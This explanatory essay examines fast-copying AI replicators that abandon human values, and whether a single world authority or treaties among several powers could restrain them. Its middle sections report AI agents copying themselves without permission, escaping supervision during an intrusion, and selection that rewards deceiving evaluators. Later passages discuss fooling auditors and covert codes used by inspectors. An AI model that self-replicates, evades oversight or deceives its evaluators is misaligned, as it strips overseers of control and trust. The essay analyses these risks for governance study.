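# Enforcing Rules Against Fast-Copying AI Agents That Abandon Human Values

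## Why some competitors cannot be bargained with

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal over many steps, such as by writing code, trading or directing other programs. Anyone who has its files and a spare computer can run a second one, and an agent with access to computers may be able to do this itself. An agent or lineage of agents that copies itself and passes its traits to the copies is a replicator. For more than twenty years, some philosophers and economists have asked what would happen if many replicators competed in a multipolar world, one with several independent powers and no authority above them.

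The worry is that whichever agents multiply fastest will come to hold most of the resources, and that an agent multiplies fastest when it uses all its resources to multiply. A value-shedding replicator drops every goal or activity that does not help it grow. If such agents win, the long future might contain a great deal of industry and nothing that people now alive would care about. Whether a rule could stop them, and who would have to enforce it, depends on how fast their share of resources would grow and on whether they would ever agree to stop.

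### Copies without a childhood

Human population growth is limited because most people do not want as many children as they could have, and biology constrains those who do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) puts the biological limit at about one child per couple per year, and each child then needs about 15 years to reach sexual maturity.

Neither limit applies to software. Bostrom was writing mainly about uploads, which are human minds that a computer runs from a detailed brain scan, but he makes the same point about artificial intelligences. A copy has the original's skills and goals from the moment it starts, so it doesn't need to be raised or taught. He thought such a population could double in days or less, with hardware limiting how fast it grows. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, cite OpenAI's report that it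 ran roughly 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematical problem in September 2026. The company ran those agents for its own purposes, so the case is evidence that one system can readily become thousands, but not that systems are multiplying on their own initiative.

Unrestricted copying would also end the growth in average income. Average income rises only while the economy grows faster than the population, as it has for the past two centuries or so, and no economy can outgrow a population that doubles every week. Bostrom concludes that unless society limits reproduction, incomes would fall until frequent copying became impossible. A scheme that guaranteed every copy a minimum income would quickly go bankrupt. Settling space would only delay the fall in income. Even if settlers moved outward at the speed of light, the rate at which they gained resources would grow roughly with the square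 of time, while unrestrained copying grows exponentially. Near subsistence, an agent that spends a tenth of its income on music has a tenth less to spend on copies.

### Two bad endings

In one of two scenarios Bostrom describes, the mindless outsourcers, engineers learn to split minds into modules and connect modules from different minds. Modules that fit a common standard work with more partners and so earn more. Uploads begin to rent modules for tasks they used to do themselves, first arithmetic, then language, and then decisions about their own lives, which a certified "executive" module makes after reading their goals. Some uploads keep their abilities out of attachment, but they are less efficient and lose ground. The end state may be an enormously productive economy of specialised modules, none of them conscious. Bostrom objects to this world because it contains no minds that can fare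 well or badly, not because it runs on silicon.

In the other scenario, "all work and no fun", consciousness survives but the activities that people value for their own sake do not. Humour, love, games, art and friendship came with dispositions that helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but those dispositions may stop helping. The fittest worker of the future might do nothing but dull, intense, repetitive labour, and such workers would fill the economy. Agents that stay conscious and still pursue things like love and art for their own sake, which Bostrom calls eudaemonic agents, lose out in both scenarios.

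He argued against assuming that evolution will keep producing better things because it has done so up to now, but he did not predict either outcome. The scenarios may also be too bleak. If a mathematics module has to fit the language module, and both have to fit whatever makes the decisions, abilities may work best in a bundle much like a human mind. Play and art may survive as signals of fitness that are hard to fake, like the peacock's tail, which only a fit bird can maintain.

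Bostrom grants both possibilities but relies on neither. He points out that much of the display in nature serves sexual selection, and that software need not reproduce sexually. An auditor could also certify an agent's qualities by inspecting it directly, which would take fewer resources than any display. Some displays have no worth in themselves, such as the ceremonies in which chiefs of the American Northwest destroyed their own wealth to outdo one another. The possibility that mental functions come bundled is harder to dismiss, since nobody yet knows which of them can be separated easily.

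### The arithmetic of shares

How quickly would eudaemonic agents lose ground? Suppose that one type of agent grows at a steady rate and everyone else at a lower one, both compounded continuously, and write Δg for the gap between the two rates. The odds of the faster type are its share of the whole divided by everyone else's share. They obey a short formula:

odds after time t = starting odds × e^(Δg·t)

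This comes from dividing one exponential by another. Growth that both sides share cancels out, so the result is the same whether the economy is booming or stagnant.

Suppose a type starts with one part in a million of the world's resources and grows 10 percentage points a year faster than the rest. It will hold half when its resources equal everyone else's, which takes ln(1,000,000) ÷ 0.10, or about 138 years. If it instead doubles every month while everyone else's resources stay constant, it will reach half in about 20 months, because a million-fold increase takes about twenty doublings.

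| The faster type's share | Growing 10 points a year faster | Doubling monthly against a static population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 92 years | 13 months |
| 50 per cent | 138 years | 20 months |
| 99 per cent | 184 years | 27 months |

For two thirds of the time it takes to reach half, the faster type holds less than 1 per cent and would look unimportant. Cutting its starting share tenfold delays the halfway point by only 23 years in the slow case and a little over three months in the fast one. This is a problem for any rule that nearly everybody keeps. Suppose that the holders of all but a millionth of the world's resources obey a limit on growth, and the rest belongs to a defector, an agent or power that breaks the rule or never accepted it. The defector then starts with the same share as the fast growers in the table.

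A population's average behaviour can change even if no agent changes its own. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, sets out a rule biologists use for selection from one generation to the next, in which a type's new share equals its old share multiplied by its reproductive success relative to the average. One model in a companion to Lo and Zhao's paper, *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), has two AI lineages whose behaviour stays fixed. The population's average behaviour still shifts because the lineages' shares shift.

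The formula assumes that descendants resemble their ancestors and that the gap in growth persists. Harris shows that when AIs design their successors instead of copying themselves, a system can do well today but leave weak descendants, and average fitness may even fall towards zero. Long-run success depends on the whole line of descendants. Harris recovers the familiar result, that the population ends up at the highest fitness it can reach, by assuming that fitness has a ceiling and that every AI has at least some minimum chance of founding a line just like itself. Software could plausibly meet the second condition, because error-correcting codes can make copies practically exact.

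It is more doubtful that such fast growth would last, because a population cannot keep doubling every month once it has to build its own computers and power stations. The 20-month figure therefore suits software spreading across existing machines, while the 138-year figure comes closer to describing a contest between whole economies.

### Losing what one has, or losing the rest

Bostrom distinguishes two ways eudaemonic agents' share of resources could fall. They might gradually lose what they have to competitors until they run out and die off, or they might keep everything they own, perhaps indefinitely, while their competitors take everything else.

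The newcomer that doubles every month can illustrate both. If the world's resources are fixed, the original population has lost half its holdings after 20 months. If the newcomer grew by using unowned matter, the original population has lost nothing and now controls half of an economy twice the size.

Bostrom thought even the peaceful version would be a disaster, because the fast growers would use up space, sunlight and matter that eudaemonic agents could have put to better use. Someone who cares mainly about the safety of people who already exist has much less reason to mind. But Bostrom also doubted that the peace would last, and he questioned whether eudaemonic agents could survive in the long run. An owner whose neighbours control nearly all the world's wealth depends on their willingness to respect property.

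### Races and locusts

In a July 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that people who discuss futures of ruinous competition tend to conflate two problems, and that a deal, the obvious remedy, solves only one of them.

Some competition leaves every party worse off than an available alternative would. In an arms race, both sides would prefer smaller arsenals and more money for other things. In a race to colonise space, each party uses up resources to arrive early, though all of them would rather go slower. In an invented example, two powers race for a region worth 100, use up 40 worth of resources between them, and end up with 30 each. If they agree to go slowly and divide the region, each gets close to 50. Such an agreement may be very hard to enforce, but every party wants it to succeed, and Carlsmith is hopeful that advanced technology will make credible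 commitments easier.

A locust, in Carlsmith's sense, is an agent that wants only to expand and consume resources as fast as it can, with no further use for them. He contrasts it with the paperclip maximiser, the stock example of an AI with a worthless goal. A paperclip maximiser has a reason to sign the agreement to go slowly, because a burnt galaxy yields no paperclips. A locust has no such reason, and might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent sooner. Both powers regretted losing the 40 units, but a locust wants to consume them. If it also likes building weapons, it gains nothing from arms control.

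An agent that wants to do something with a galaxy cannot simply copy a locust's strategy of burning the galaxy, because it would give up its own purpose. This is a counterexample to the strategy-stealing assumption, which holds that agents with good values can copy whatever strategy their rivals use and so have no inherent disadvantage.

Threats might still work on a locust. If it expected to lose a war, it could accept a limited territory, since that would leave it something to consume. But this bargain would already be a form of enforcement, because it would last only as long as the other side had the power to destroy the locust. The locust would test the boundary whenever its odds improved.

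Carlsmith therefore sees two options: prevent such agents from arising, or keep them too weak to matter. His examples include a ban on creating agents with locust-like values and enforced limits on space settlement, reproduction, growth, technical progress and military power. He finds the list frightening and compares such limits to Cronus eating his children because a prophecy said they would overthrow him. A power strong enough to enforce them might become tyrannical, or just stagnant and incompetent. It might also cause lock-in, where rules, values or rulers become practically impossible to change. He still thinks the best futures require a good deal of constraint on locust-like agents.

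How much is at stake is debatable. One commenter on the transcript saw perhaps an 80 per cent chance that defence beats attack in most respects in space, and estimated that ignoring locusts altogether would reduce the future's expected value by about 20 per cent. Carlsmith warns against picturing a locust world as mindless slime, since its inhabitants would have to be clever enough to build spaceships. If consciousness comes with any mind that can model itself and the world, they would be conscious too. He is less optimistic about pleasure and beauty.

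Pure locusts may also be rare, but Carlsmith describes how competition can favour agents that are more like them. An agent gains an edge if it starts to value power or growth for its own sake. It may also gain one by reflecting less, or by not caring whether its descendants share its values, because it then spends no effort making sure they do. A population could change in this way without anyone intending it.

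### Is AI development Darwinian at all?

That slide assumes that something like natural selection will act on AI systems, and researchers disagree about whether it will. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that it would, because AI development meets the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, the variants differ in how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring inherit those differences. Because natural selection tends to produce selfish creatures, Hendrycks expected the most successful AIs to be selfish too.

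Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that the three conditions are too weak to support that conclusion. Dog breeding meets them too, yet it has produced meek, obedient animals, because breeders seldom breed dogs that bite people. They treat human control of reproduction as the mark of domestication. Engineers with some foresight decide which AI systems to build, release and drop, so AI development more closely resembles dog breeding than evolution in the wild. They accept that domesticated AIs could still be dangerous, since breeders have produced fighting dogs and an army could select AIs for lethality. They also concede that Hendrycks's fears would be justified if AIs "go feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing time and money.

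In *Evolvable AI*, published in April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. They fear that human control in breeder scenarios is unstable. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, imperfect control selects most strongly for traits that escape it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. AI developers also select for intelligence, the trait a system would need to escape, whereas farmers bred livestock for traits that left farmers in control.

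Boudry thinks this overstates how near the danger is. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), he writes that selection pressures and control over reproduction are what matter, and that humans control reproduction for now. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry point to experiments in which AI systems replicated without an explicit prompt, or copied themselves without permission by exploiting weaknesses in the host machine. They add that people can judge complex AI systems only by their outward behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to test for. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry largely accepts the point about outward behaviour but notes that dog breeders worked the same way for millennia. He thinks today's AIs have no drives of their own, but he still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild.

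Mathematical models published the same year suggest that much depends on how well people can judge the AIs they select. In Harris's model, humans decide which AIs get computing power. If an AI can get more by deceiving its evaluators as well as by real ability, selection favours both deception and ability. Lo and Zhao find a more hopeful mechanism. Copies of one system share weaknesses and tend to fail together, so a lineage that people choose to restore after a failure has a long-run advantage, which can favour behaviour that helps people. Helpful systems lose this advantage if people cannot tell them from the others, or if AIs become able to restore themselves. Good behaviour that depends on human restrictions may erode once those restrictions end.

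Boudry's description seems to fit AI in 2026 better, since companies still decide which models exist, but the fit is starting to weaken. Lo and Zhao cite a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part in an intrusion into another company's systems. Those agents escaped supervision, but they were still well short of founding a lineage that funds itself. A regulator would need to know how far along this path a given system is, and Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, complain that the distinction between breeder and ecosystem will be hard to use until someone turns it into measurable thresholds.

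However, the argument about locusts requires less than Hendrycks claimed. It requires only heredity and a difference in growth rates, and deliberate design can supply both. A multipolar world has many actors designing agents. If one of them knowingly builds the fastest-growing agent it can, the result may be close to a locust, and the share formula will apply to it just as it would to a product of blind mutation.

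### What could stop competition from deciding

If some competitors will not agree to stop, something else has to stop them or make them harmless. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi considers what could do this. The danger is what Assadi calls an evolutionary future, in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen, though such a future is not bad by definition.

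Farming is the historical example. It fed more people from the same land than hunting and gathering did, so farmers tended to win when the two groups fought over territory. Over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer, even though early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers and humanity never chose the change.

Assadi names three conditions that could, in principle, prevent this. A world government could ban practices that bring a military or economic advantage. Strong multilateral coordination could let separate powers hold back together. A strong defensive advantage could make territory so easy to hold that a community can ignore its competitors and live as it likes. Some hunter-gatherers on remote islands, perhaps including the Andamanese in the Indian Ocean, had this advantage while farmers lacked the ships to reach them. Bostrom held that only a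 singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, could prevent this.

Locusts, fast-copying AI agents that have abandoned human values, limit what treaties and defensive advantages can achieve. A voluntary treaty helps only if its members can together restrain whoever refuses to join. A defensive advantage protects what its holders already have, but it doesn't stop faster-growing agents from claiming everything that no one owns yet.

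Assadi then turns the conditions into a lower bound on probability:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Assadi recommends no particular values. With illustrative values of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, the product is 0.21, a chance of at least about one in five. Including a 10 per cent chance of extinction or AI takeover beforehand means multiplying by 0.9, which gives 0.19.

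The figure is a minimum because any of the three conditions might hold and still fail to help. For example, a world government could decline to ban anything. But this assumes that competition is bound to decide the future when all three conditions are missing, and someone who doubts that could give a lower figure.

Estimating the three factors separately would also be a mistake. The mistrust that keeps states from forming a world government is likely to keep them from coordinating strongly too, so the second factor should be higher than it would seem on its own. Defensive advantage depends more on weapons and physics than on trust, so it is the most likely of the three to remain if states fail to cooperate.

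## The case for a single world authority

A world government is the most direct of the three conditions that could stop competition from deciding the future. Bostrom argued in 2004 that if unguided competition would destroy what people value, only a single world authority, or "singleton", could prevent that in the long run.

Bostrom argues that a victory for fast-copying agents would not be good just because they had proved fitter, since a plague that killed every mammal would also have proved fitter than the mammals. He also argues that this outcome is avoidable, because nothing in evolutionary theory stops people from foreseeing where selection leads and changing the conditions it works under. They would have to act together, because if only some of them hold back, the rest will outgrow them.

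### Why prevention falls short

One option is to prevent replicators that abandon human values from ever appearing. Bostrom thinks an advanced society could nearly eliminate random copying errors. Operators could compare a copied upload with its original several times before running it. Engineers could encrypt a machine's control system so that almost any random change would destroy the machine instead of altering it.

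But new types of agent can also arise when uploads share mental modules, because the uploads may end up with traits that nobody foresaw from the modules alone. A new ability may also combine badly with an old one, and an agent's preferences may change as it matures or meets new ideas. To rule all this out, a society might have to forbid experiment, self-improvement and social change, and Bostrom considers such a static world bad in itself.

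Prevention would also come too late. Some people alive today would upload if they could, make many copies of themselves and give up leisure to make more. Their descendants would eventually dominate even if no new fast growers arose, and Bostrom sees no practical and ethical way to remove such people from the population. AI systems pose an equivalent problem, since it takes only one developer willing to build a fast grower. Bostrom would still use prevention as a supplement where it is easy and the harm is clear, for example through a law against building powerful AIs with goals hostile to human values.

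### Taxes, subsidies and a few bans

The remaining option is to change the fitness function, the conditions that determine which kinds of agent multiply. Laws and customs are already among those conditions, so which agents count as strong depends partly on the rules they live under. Bostrom therefore rejects the complaint that intervention would prop up the weak.

Bostrom prefers that the authority tax the outsourcing of mental functions and subsidise eudaemonic minds, rather than ban outsourcing. A ban would lose all the work that outsourcing does best. Under a tax, outsourcing would continue where it brought the highest returns, and the authority could set the tax at whatever level kept eudaemonic agents thriving. Bostrom would consider a ban only on creating the most dangerous types of agent.

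He wants to maximise the wealth that eudaemonic agents hold, or at least keep it from falling to zero. He does not want to get rid of every other kind of agent, because robots that own property but feel nothing might shrink the eudaemonic agents' share of the world's wealth while adding so much to the total that those agents end up richer.

People may need subsidies even for activities they already value, such as music. Bostrom doubts that paying for these activities themselves would be enough, partly because their property may not be safe. Powerful competitors could seize it in a coup, or lobby for laws that gradually transfer it.

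Values may also drift. If a few eudaemonic agents in each generation lose interest in anything but growth, the eudaemonic share of the population will tend to shrink unless as many growth-maximisers change in the other direction, and there is no obvious reason why they would. An upload could partly guard against drift by appointing a copy of its earlier self to reverse any change that the earlier self would have rejected. Finally, a million people might all want eudaemonic life to exist in the distant future, but each person's contribution would make almost no difference, so each would spend the money on something else.

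### Selection one level up

In an invented example, two groups in one country start with equal wealth and earn 10 per cent a year on it, compounded continuously. The growers reinvest everything. The eudaemonic group spends 3 percentage points of its return on its own ends, so its wealth grows at 7 per cent. The growers' wealth doubles relative to the eudaemonic group's every 23 years, and after about 153 years the eudaemonic group's share of their combined wealth has fallen from half to 1 per cent.

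Suppose the government takes 1.5 per cent of the growers' wealth each year and gives it to the eudaemonic group. Both groups then grow at 8.5 per cent, and their shares stay equal for as long as the transfer continues. But a neighbouring country has no such tax, and everybody there reinvests. It still grows at 10 per cent, so its wealth doubles relative to the first country's in about 46 years.

The transfer itself doesn't use up any wealth. The first country grows more slowly because half its wealth belongs to people who spend part of their return. Without the tax, its growth would also start at 8.5 per cent, but would climb towards 10 per cent as the growers' share of wealth rose. The tax keeps growth at 8.5 per cent by preventing that shift. In this example, the government can't both protect its eudaemonic citizens from competition at home and keep pace with the country next door.

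Bostrom concludes that selection would return, acting on powers instead of individuals. Those that maximised output would outperform the rest, and a power that favoured eudaemonic life would shrink, disappear or repeal its policy. A government might repeal it early, since one that expects to fall behind has reason to act before it does.

The economics of uploads could speed this up. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) considers economies that double in weeks. At that pace, a country with lax rules could soon hold most of the world's economic and military power, and others might drop their rules to avoid falling behind. If the lax economy doubled every four weeks and the strict one every five, the ratio of the lax economy's size to the strict one's would double every 20 weeks.

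A singleton, or single world authority, has no rivals to fall behind, so it could accept growth of 8.5 per cent indefinitely and use the resources that faster growth would require for whatever its inhabitants valued.

### How loose a singleton can be

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) uses the term "singleton" for something much broader than a world state with a capital and an army. A singleton must be able to prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside. It must also control the main features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies were within reach.

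A democratic world republic could count as a singleton, as could a dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful AI. Bostrom's 2004 essay also includes a stable alliance of leading powers. A singleton might not even have a central office. For example, a moral code might tell its followers to give one another preferential treatment. Once enough agents follow the code and can tell who else does, outsiders gain by joining, and it may spread to everyone. If it then coordinates the behaviour of the whole world, it is a singleton. A locust might join such a code while it was weak and abandon it later, so the followers would need a way to detect and punish defection.

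Bostrom also thinks a singleton could interfere very little. An AI might maintain security so discreetly that people hardly noticed it, and leave them to pursue their own goals. It could permit new ways of living because it would keep the power to step in if one turned dangerous.

That freedom depends on how quickly the singleton notices trouble. A lineage that doubles every month can grow from a millionth of the world's resources to 1 per cent in a little over 13 months. A singleton that allows experiments with copying therefore has to watch them closely, so it could not be quite as unobtrusive as Bostrom suggests.

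A singleton would also lose some of the ways a divided world corrects its mistakes. If one country adopts a ruinous economic system, others may overtake it, its people may emigrate, and its citizens can see from more successful neighbours what they could have instead. A bad singleton would have no neighbours, and its errors, including tyranny, might become permanent. Bostrom suggests that a good one could keep a variety of societies within its borders to reduce this danger.

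### Agreement, conquest or war

In 2005 Bostrom thought it "more likely true than not" that life originating on Earth would eventually form a singleton. He pointed to how political units have grown, from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states, nations and international bodies. Assadi notes the same trend but adds that no state has ever ruled the whole world. Even a world government that lasted a million years would cover only a tiny part of the time before the Earth becomes uninhabitable.

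States might create a single world authority by agreement, with national elites gradually handing over power. Present institutions are far from this. Assadi explains that if the International Atomic Energy Agency finds a country building a bomb in breach of its treaty obligations, it can withhold help with civilian nuclear power but cannot use force. The push for a world authority might come from an unexpected source. In the year 600, someone wondering whether one state would come to rule the Middle East and North Africa would have thought of the Persian and Byzantine empires and missed the rise of Islam. A disaster could also speed up the creation of a world authority, as the two world wars did for the League of Nations and the United Nations.

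In *Superintelligence*, published ten years after his first essay on the subject, Bostrom (2014) considers an agency strong enough to enforce a treaty against the states that signed it. He concludes that if the treaty covered their vital security interests, the agency would in effect be a singleton. The states might be able to trust it if they oversaw its design together and knew how to give an AI reliable motives. A commenter on *Gradual paths to collective flourishing* cites a similar idea from the AI 2027 forecast, in which American and Chinese superintelligences together design an AI, Consensus-1, to enforce a treaty between them.

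Agreement can fail even when everybody would gain from it. Bostrom imagines an AI that can make irrevocable commitments that others can verify. If a deal requires its participation, the AI could commit first to refusing anything less than 99 per cent of the gains. The others would then have to choose between 1 per cent and nothing. If two such agents had each committed to demanding most of the gains, they could not reach a deal and might go to war.

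Conquest is another possibility, particularly if growth speeds up in one place first. The Industrial Revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1 per cent to about 15 per cent. Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration might take a country from about 15 per cent, roughly the share of China or the United States, to perhaps 95 per cent. That country's output would have to grow about 108-fold relative to the rest of the world's, whereas Britain's grew about 17-fold. Growth on Britain's scale would take a country from 15 per cent to about three quarters of world output.

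Wealth also doesn't translate neatly into military power. Assadi points out that North Korea has about a twentieth of South Korea's output but far more than a twentieth of its political influence, because it has nuclear weapons and could shell Seoul. And if only one country could block nuclear missiles, it might conquer the world without being much richer than the others.

AI could make a small head start decisive. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, two projects reach superintelligence a few days apart, and neither can dominate the other. Research then runs thousands or millions of times faster, so the leader may develop a further breakthrough, such as a new weapon, and use it before its rival catches up. Retaliation would also deter digital attackers less, since they could restore their dead from backups. But Bostrom adds that the lead would give no such advantage if spying and imitation sped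 up as much as research.

The last route is a general war. Bostrom expects shifting alliances, with eudaemonic agents and growth-maximisers fighting on each side. Advanced agents might be able to commit permanently and verifiably to an alliance, perhaps by letting their partners scan their minds. Rival coalitions would then compete to recruit uncommitted agents, and some eudaemonic agents might secure good terms from the eventual winner. Since no member could leave after the victory, these agents' safety would be guaranteed. The winning alliance would itself be a singleton, and Bostrom argues that the parties would do better to create one without the war.

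Opinion is divided on whether this will happen. *The Time of Perils* (2025) argues that, according to several prominent theories of international relations, humanity is likely to unite under a world system of governance if it avoids extinction. Such a system would consist of institutions and norms that settle disputes and reduce rivalry between great powers, which is less than Bostrom requires. In *Will transformative AI result in a singleton* (2023), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, 59 forecasters put the chance at 33 per cent. That figure is compatible with Bostrom's because he was asking whether a singleton would ever form, by any route.

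Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, considers a world of many powers more probable, partly because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns, physical limits slow hardware growth, and the leading competitors are close together. Earlier predictions have also failed. A commenter on *Pause at least after unipolarity* recalls that in 1950 the philosopher Bertrand Russell predicted a global war, a world government or a population collapse by 2000. The commenter also cites the AI researcher Richard Ngo's suspicion that a single centre of power seems natural partly because centralised solutions are easier to imagine.

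### Must the tax cost growth?

Bostrom assumes that a eudaemonic policy lowers a power's output. He allows an exception for a policy that also maximises productivity, which would not put anyone at a disadvantage. If music and friendship made the eudaemonic group better workers and so recovered half of what it spent on them, the gap between the two groups would shrink to 1.5 points. The government could then close the gap with a transfer of 0.75 points, and the foreign rival would need about 92 years to double its relative wealth.

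The cost also depends on how much eudaemonic life a country wants to protect. If its eudaemonic citizens hold only a tenth of the wealth, a much lighter tax will keep their share steady.

| Share of wealth in eudaemonic hands | Yearly tax on the growers' wealth | Growth of the country | Time for the untaxed rival to double its relative wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 1.5 per cent | 8.5 per cent | 46 years |
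| 10 per cent | 0.3 per cent | 9.7 per cent | 231 years |
| 1 per cent | 0.03 per cent | 9.97 per cent | 2,310 years |

A country could therefore keep a small eudaemonic minority for centuries with little competitive disadvantage. That would not satisfy Bostrom, because he wants eudaemonic agents to have as many resources as possible. Someone who mainly wants such life to survive needs a singleton less, although even a small disadvantage matters over thousands of years.

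Competition between countries may also be weaker than the example implies. Assadi notes that many governments restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and the restrictions seem to hold their economies back. Many other economically harmful practices also persist. He doubts that this will last. Such practices can survive now because incomes are far above subsistence and technology changes too quickly for any set of institutions to displace the others. If growth and invention slow down, competition may eliminate these practices.

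### Rivals inside the singleton

Bostrom recognises that a singleton without external rivals would still contain competitors, and says that it must regulate its internal affairs so that no challenge to its constitution can arise. The tax and subsidy are supposed to provide much of this regulation, but they would also create a new incentive.

In the 8.5 per cent economy described earlier, a grower might manage to pass as eudaemonic. It would then receive 1.5 per cent instead of paying it, while still spending nothing on music. Its wealth would grow at 11.5 per cent, 3 points faster than everyone else's. The tax was meant to remove this same 3-point advantage, which would now go to whoever is best at deceiving the tax office. Harris's model of AI selection has the same weakness, since it favours deception wherever deception wins resources. Whether the tax works would depend largely on the auditors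 whom Bostrom expects to inspect minds directly.

The officials would also compete. An agency that finds more threats to suppress can ask for a bigger budget, and if its staff are software, it can turn the money into more staff within hours. Bostrom warns against assuming that every singleton would keep expanding its powers like a large human bureaucracy, but the designers of one would still have to find a way to prevent that expansion.

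Shulman offers the most specific remedy. The government would test an upload thoroughly, save it in a state it trusted, and staff the police, army and civil service with copies. After a short period of work, each official would be replaced by a fresh copy from the saved state, so that none had time to develop new loyalties. There might be as many of these officials as other residents. Shulman expects the members of some groups of copies to accept deletion for the good of the group, and calls such a group a superorganism. Bostrom took up the idea in 2014, arguing that organisations whose members all share one goal would waste less effort on supervision and office politics, and could therefore grow larger, perhaps to a global scale.

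But superorganisms would also exist outside the government. Shulman argues that in an unregulated market they would outcompete uploads that cared about their own survival, because an employer could save a worker at its most alert, run a copy for one short task, delete it and repeat the process with a new copy. A singleton that let superorganisms multiply might face several factions as disciplined as its own police.

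Resetting the officials also prevents them from learning from experience, so somebody has to decide when to replace the saved state and with what. Factions would fight over that decision. If nobody is ever allowed to replace the saved state, the first version's mistakes become permanent, along with any flaw that all the copies share.

Assadi does not count competition as a loss of control when someone has deliberately set it up, as when firms compete for customers or politicians for votes. A singleton could safely allow a lot of this competition, as long as winning never gave anyone the power to rewrite the constitution.

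### Would most of the world be enough?

Suppose a coalition holds 99 per cent of the world's wealth and protects its eudaemonic members with the transfer described above, while a holdout with the remaining 1 per cent grows 1.5 percentage points a year faster. The holdout would need about 306 years to catch up. In that time the coalition could refuse to trade with it, suspend its own eudaemonic spending for a while to keep pace, or disarm it. The coalition doesn't have to rule the holdout, as long as it stays united and acts before the gap closes. If the holdout's relative wealth doubled every 20 weeks, the coalition would have only about two and a half years to act.

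This weakens the claim that only a singleton would do, but the coalition might itself perhaps be a singleton under another name. If it could stop any challenger whenever it chose, and its members could not break away, it would come close to the stable alliance on Bostrom's list of possible singletons. Assadi finds the boundary just as hard to draw, since he cannot tell whether the United States was one state or many under the Articles of Confederation, between 1781 and 1789. A worldwide version would be equally hard to classify.

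Bostrom defines a singleton so broadly that his argument gives little support to world government in the ordinary sense. It better supports the narrower conclusion that somebody must be able to restrain every serious competitor for as long as competition would otherwise do harm. In 2004, Bostrom left open whether anyone should promote a singleton at the time, since it might reduce some risks while increasing others, such as permanent oppression. He has since recommended using times of relative peace to build stronger mechanisms for settling international disputes, which separate states could begin without merging.

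## The case for treaties among several powers

Separate parties can sometimes restrain one another without a higher authority. Assadi gives the example of the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, who agreed in the 1970s to limit fishing licences to avoid exhausting their waters. They divided the area into numbered spots, drew lots for a starting place and moved along one spot a day, so everyone had a turn at the best ones. The fishers policed the scheme themselves.

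The fishers could see each other's boats, and no fleet could grow a thousandfold over a winter. AI-run powers would have neither advantage, so anyone who wants treaties to replace a singleton has to explain how the powers could trust each other without them.

### Why a deal can fail

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational states fight when they know beforehand that war is destructive. Suppose that two powers dispute territory worth 100, that both give the first a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, and that each would suffer damage worth 10 from fighting. War is then worth 50 to the first power and 30 to the second, so any division that gives the first between 50 and 70 leaves both better off than fighting. The width of this range equals the two sides' combined damage, so a more destructive war leaves more room for agreement.

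Fearon allows one exception, a state that enjoys fighting for its own sake, and a locust comes close to this.

Prosperity may also make deals easier, because someone who already has plenty gains little by taking a neighbour's share. Assadi cites work by Ben Garfinkel suggesting that as people grow richer, they become satisfied quickly enough for conflict to lose its appeal. But this depends on present human psychology, which may change. A replicator that has abandoned human values can turn every extra unit of resources into more copies, so wealth would not make it more peaceful.

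Fearon finds two main obstacles to a deal between parties that want one. The first is private information. Each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and has reason to mislead. The second is commitment, since a side may be unable to promise credibly that it will keep the bargain later. He gives less weight to prizes that nobody can divide, such as a throne, because the parties can usually take turns or compensate the loser. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) treats even these cases as failures of commitment, because two claimants could draw lots for a throne if each trusted the other to accept the result.

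### Showing strength without giving it away

Before the war of 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. With the stakes and costs of the example above, a Russia that expected to win 95 per cent of the time would have held out for at least 85, and Japan would have conceded no more than 60. Fearon explains that Japan had far better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. It could not use this knowledge to win concessions, because the Russians had no reason to believe a boast, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have helped them prepare.

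Assadi describes technology that might solve this problem. A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical way to convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A country might one day use something like it to prove that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack, without disclosing where its weapons are. Reliable lie detectors, if anyone invents them, would let leaders prove their resolve. But technology may improve deception just as much, and Assadi thinks it is too early to be confident about which effect will be stronger.

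Shulman proposed a more specific solution in 2010, for a world in which each government consists of copies of one trusted upload. A treaty to limit dangerous technology needs verification, a way for each party to check that the others are complying. Each government would therefore contribute copies to joint inspection teams, which would work inside every member's territory and test its inhabitants for violations. The teams would run inside open-source software designed to protect them from tampering. All inspectors would examine the same sensor feeds, and each would have an independent way to alert the outside world.

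The inspectors would see military secrets, so Shulman adds two safeguards. They could send only short, public messages, which leave little room for codes. They would also be reset regularly to a saved state, erasing their memory of what they had seen. A team that sends one yes-or-no message at a fixed time each day can smuggle out at most 365 bits a year, or about 46 letters of text. A thousand teams could smuggle out as much text as a long magazine article, but only if their members could agree on a code and hide it from the inspectors working beside them.

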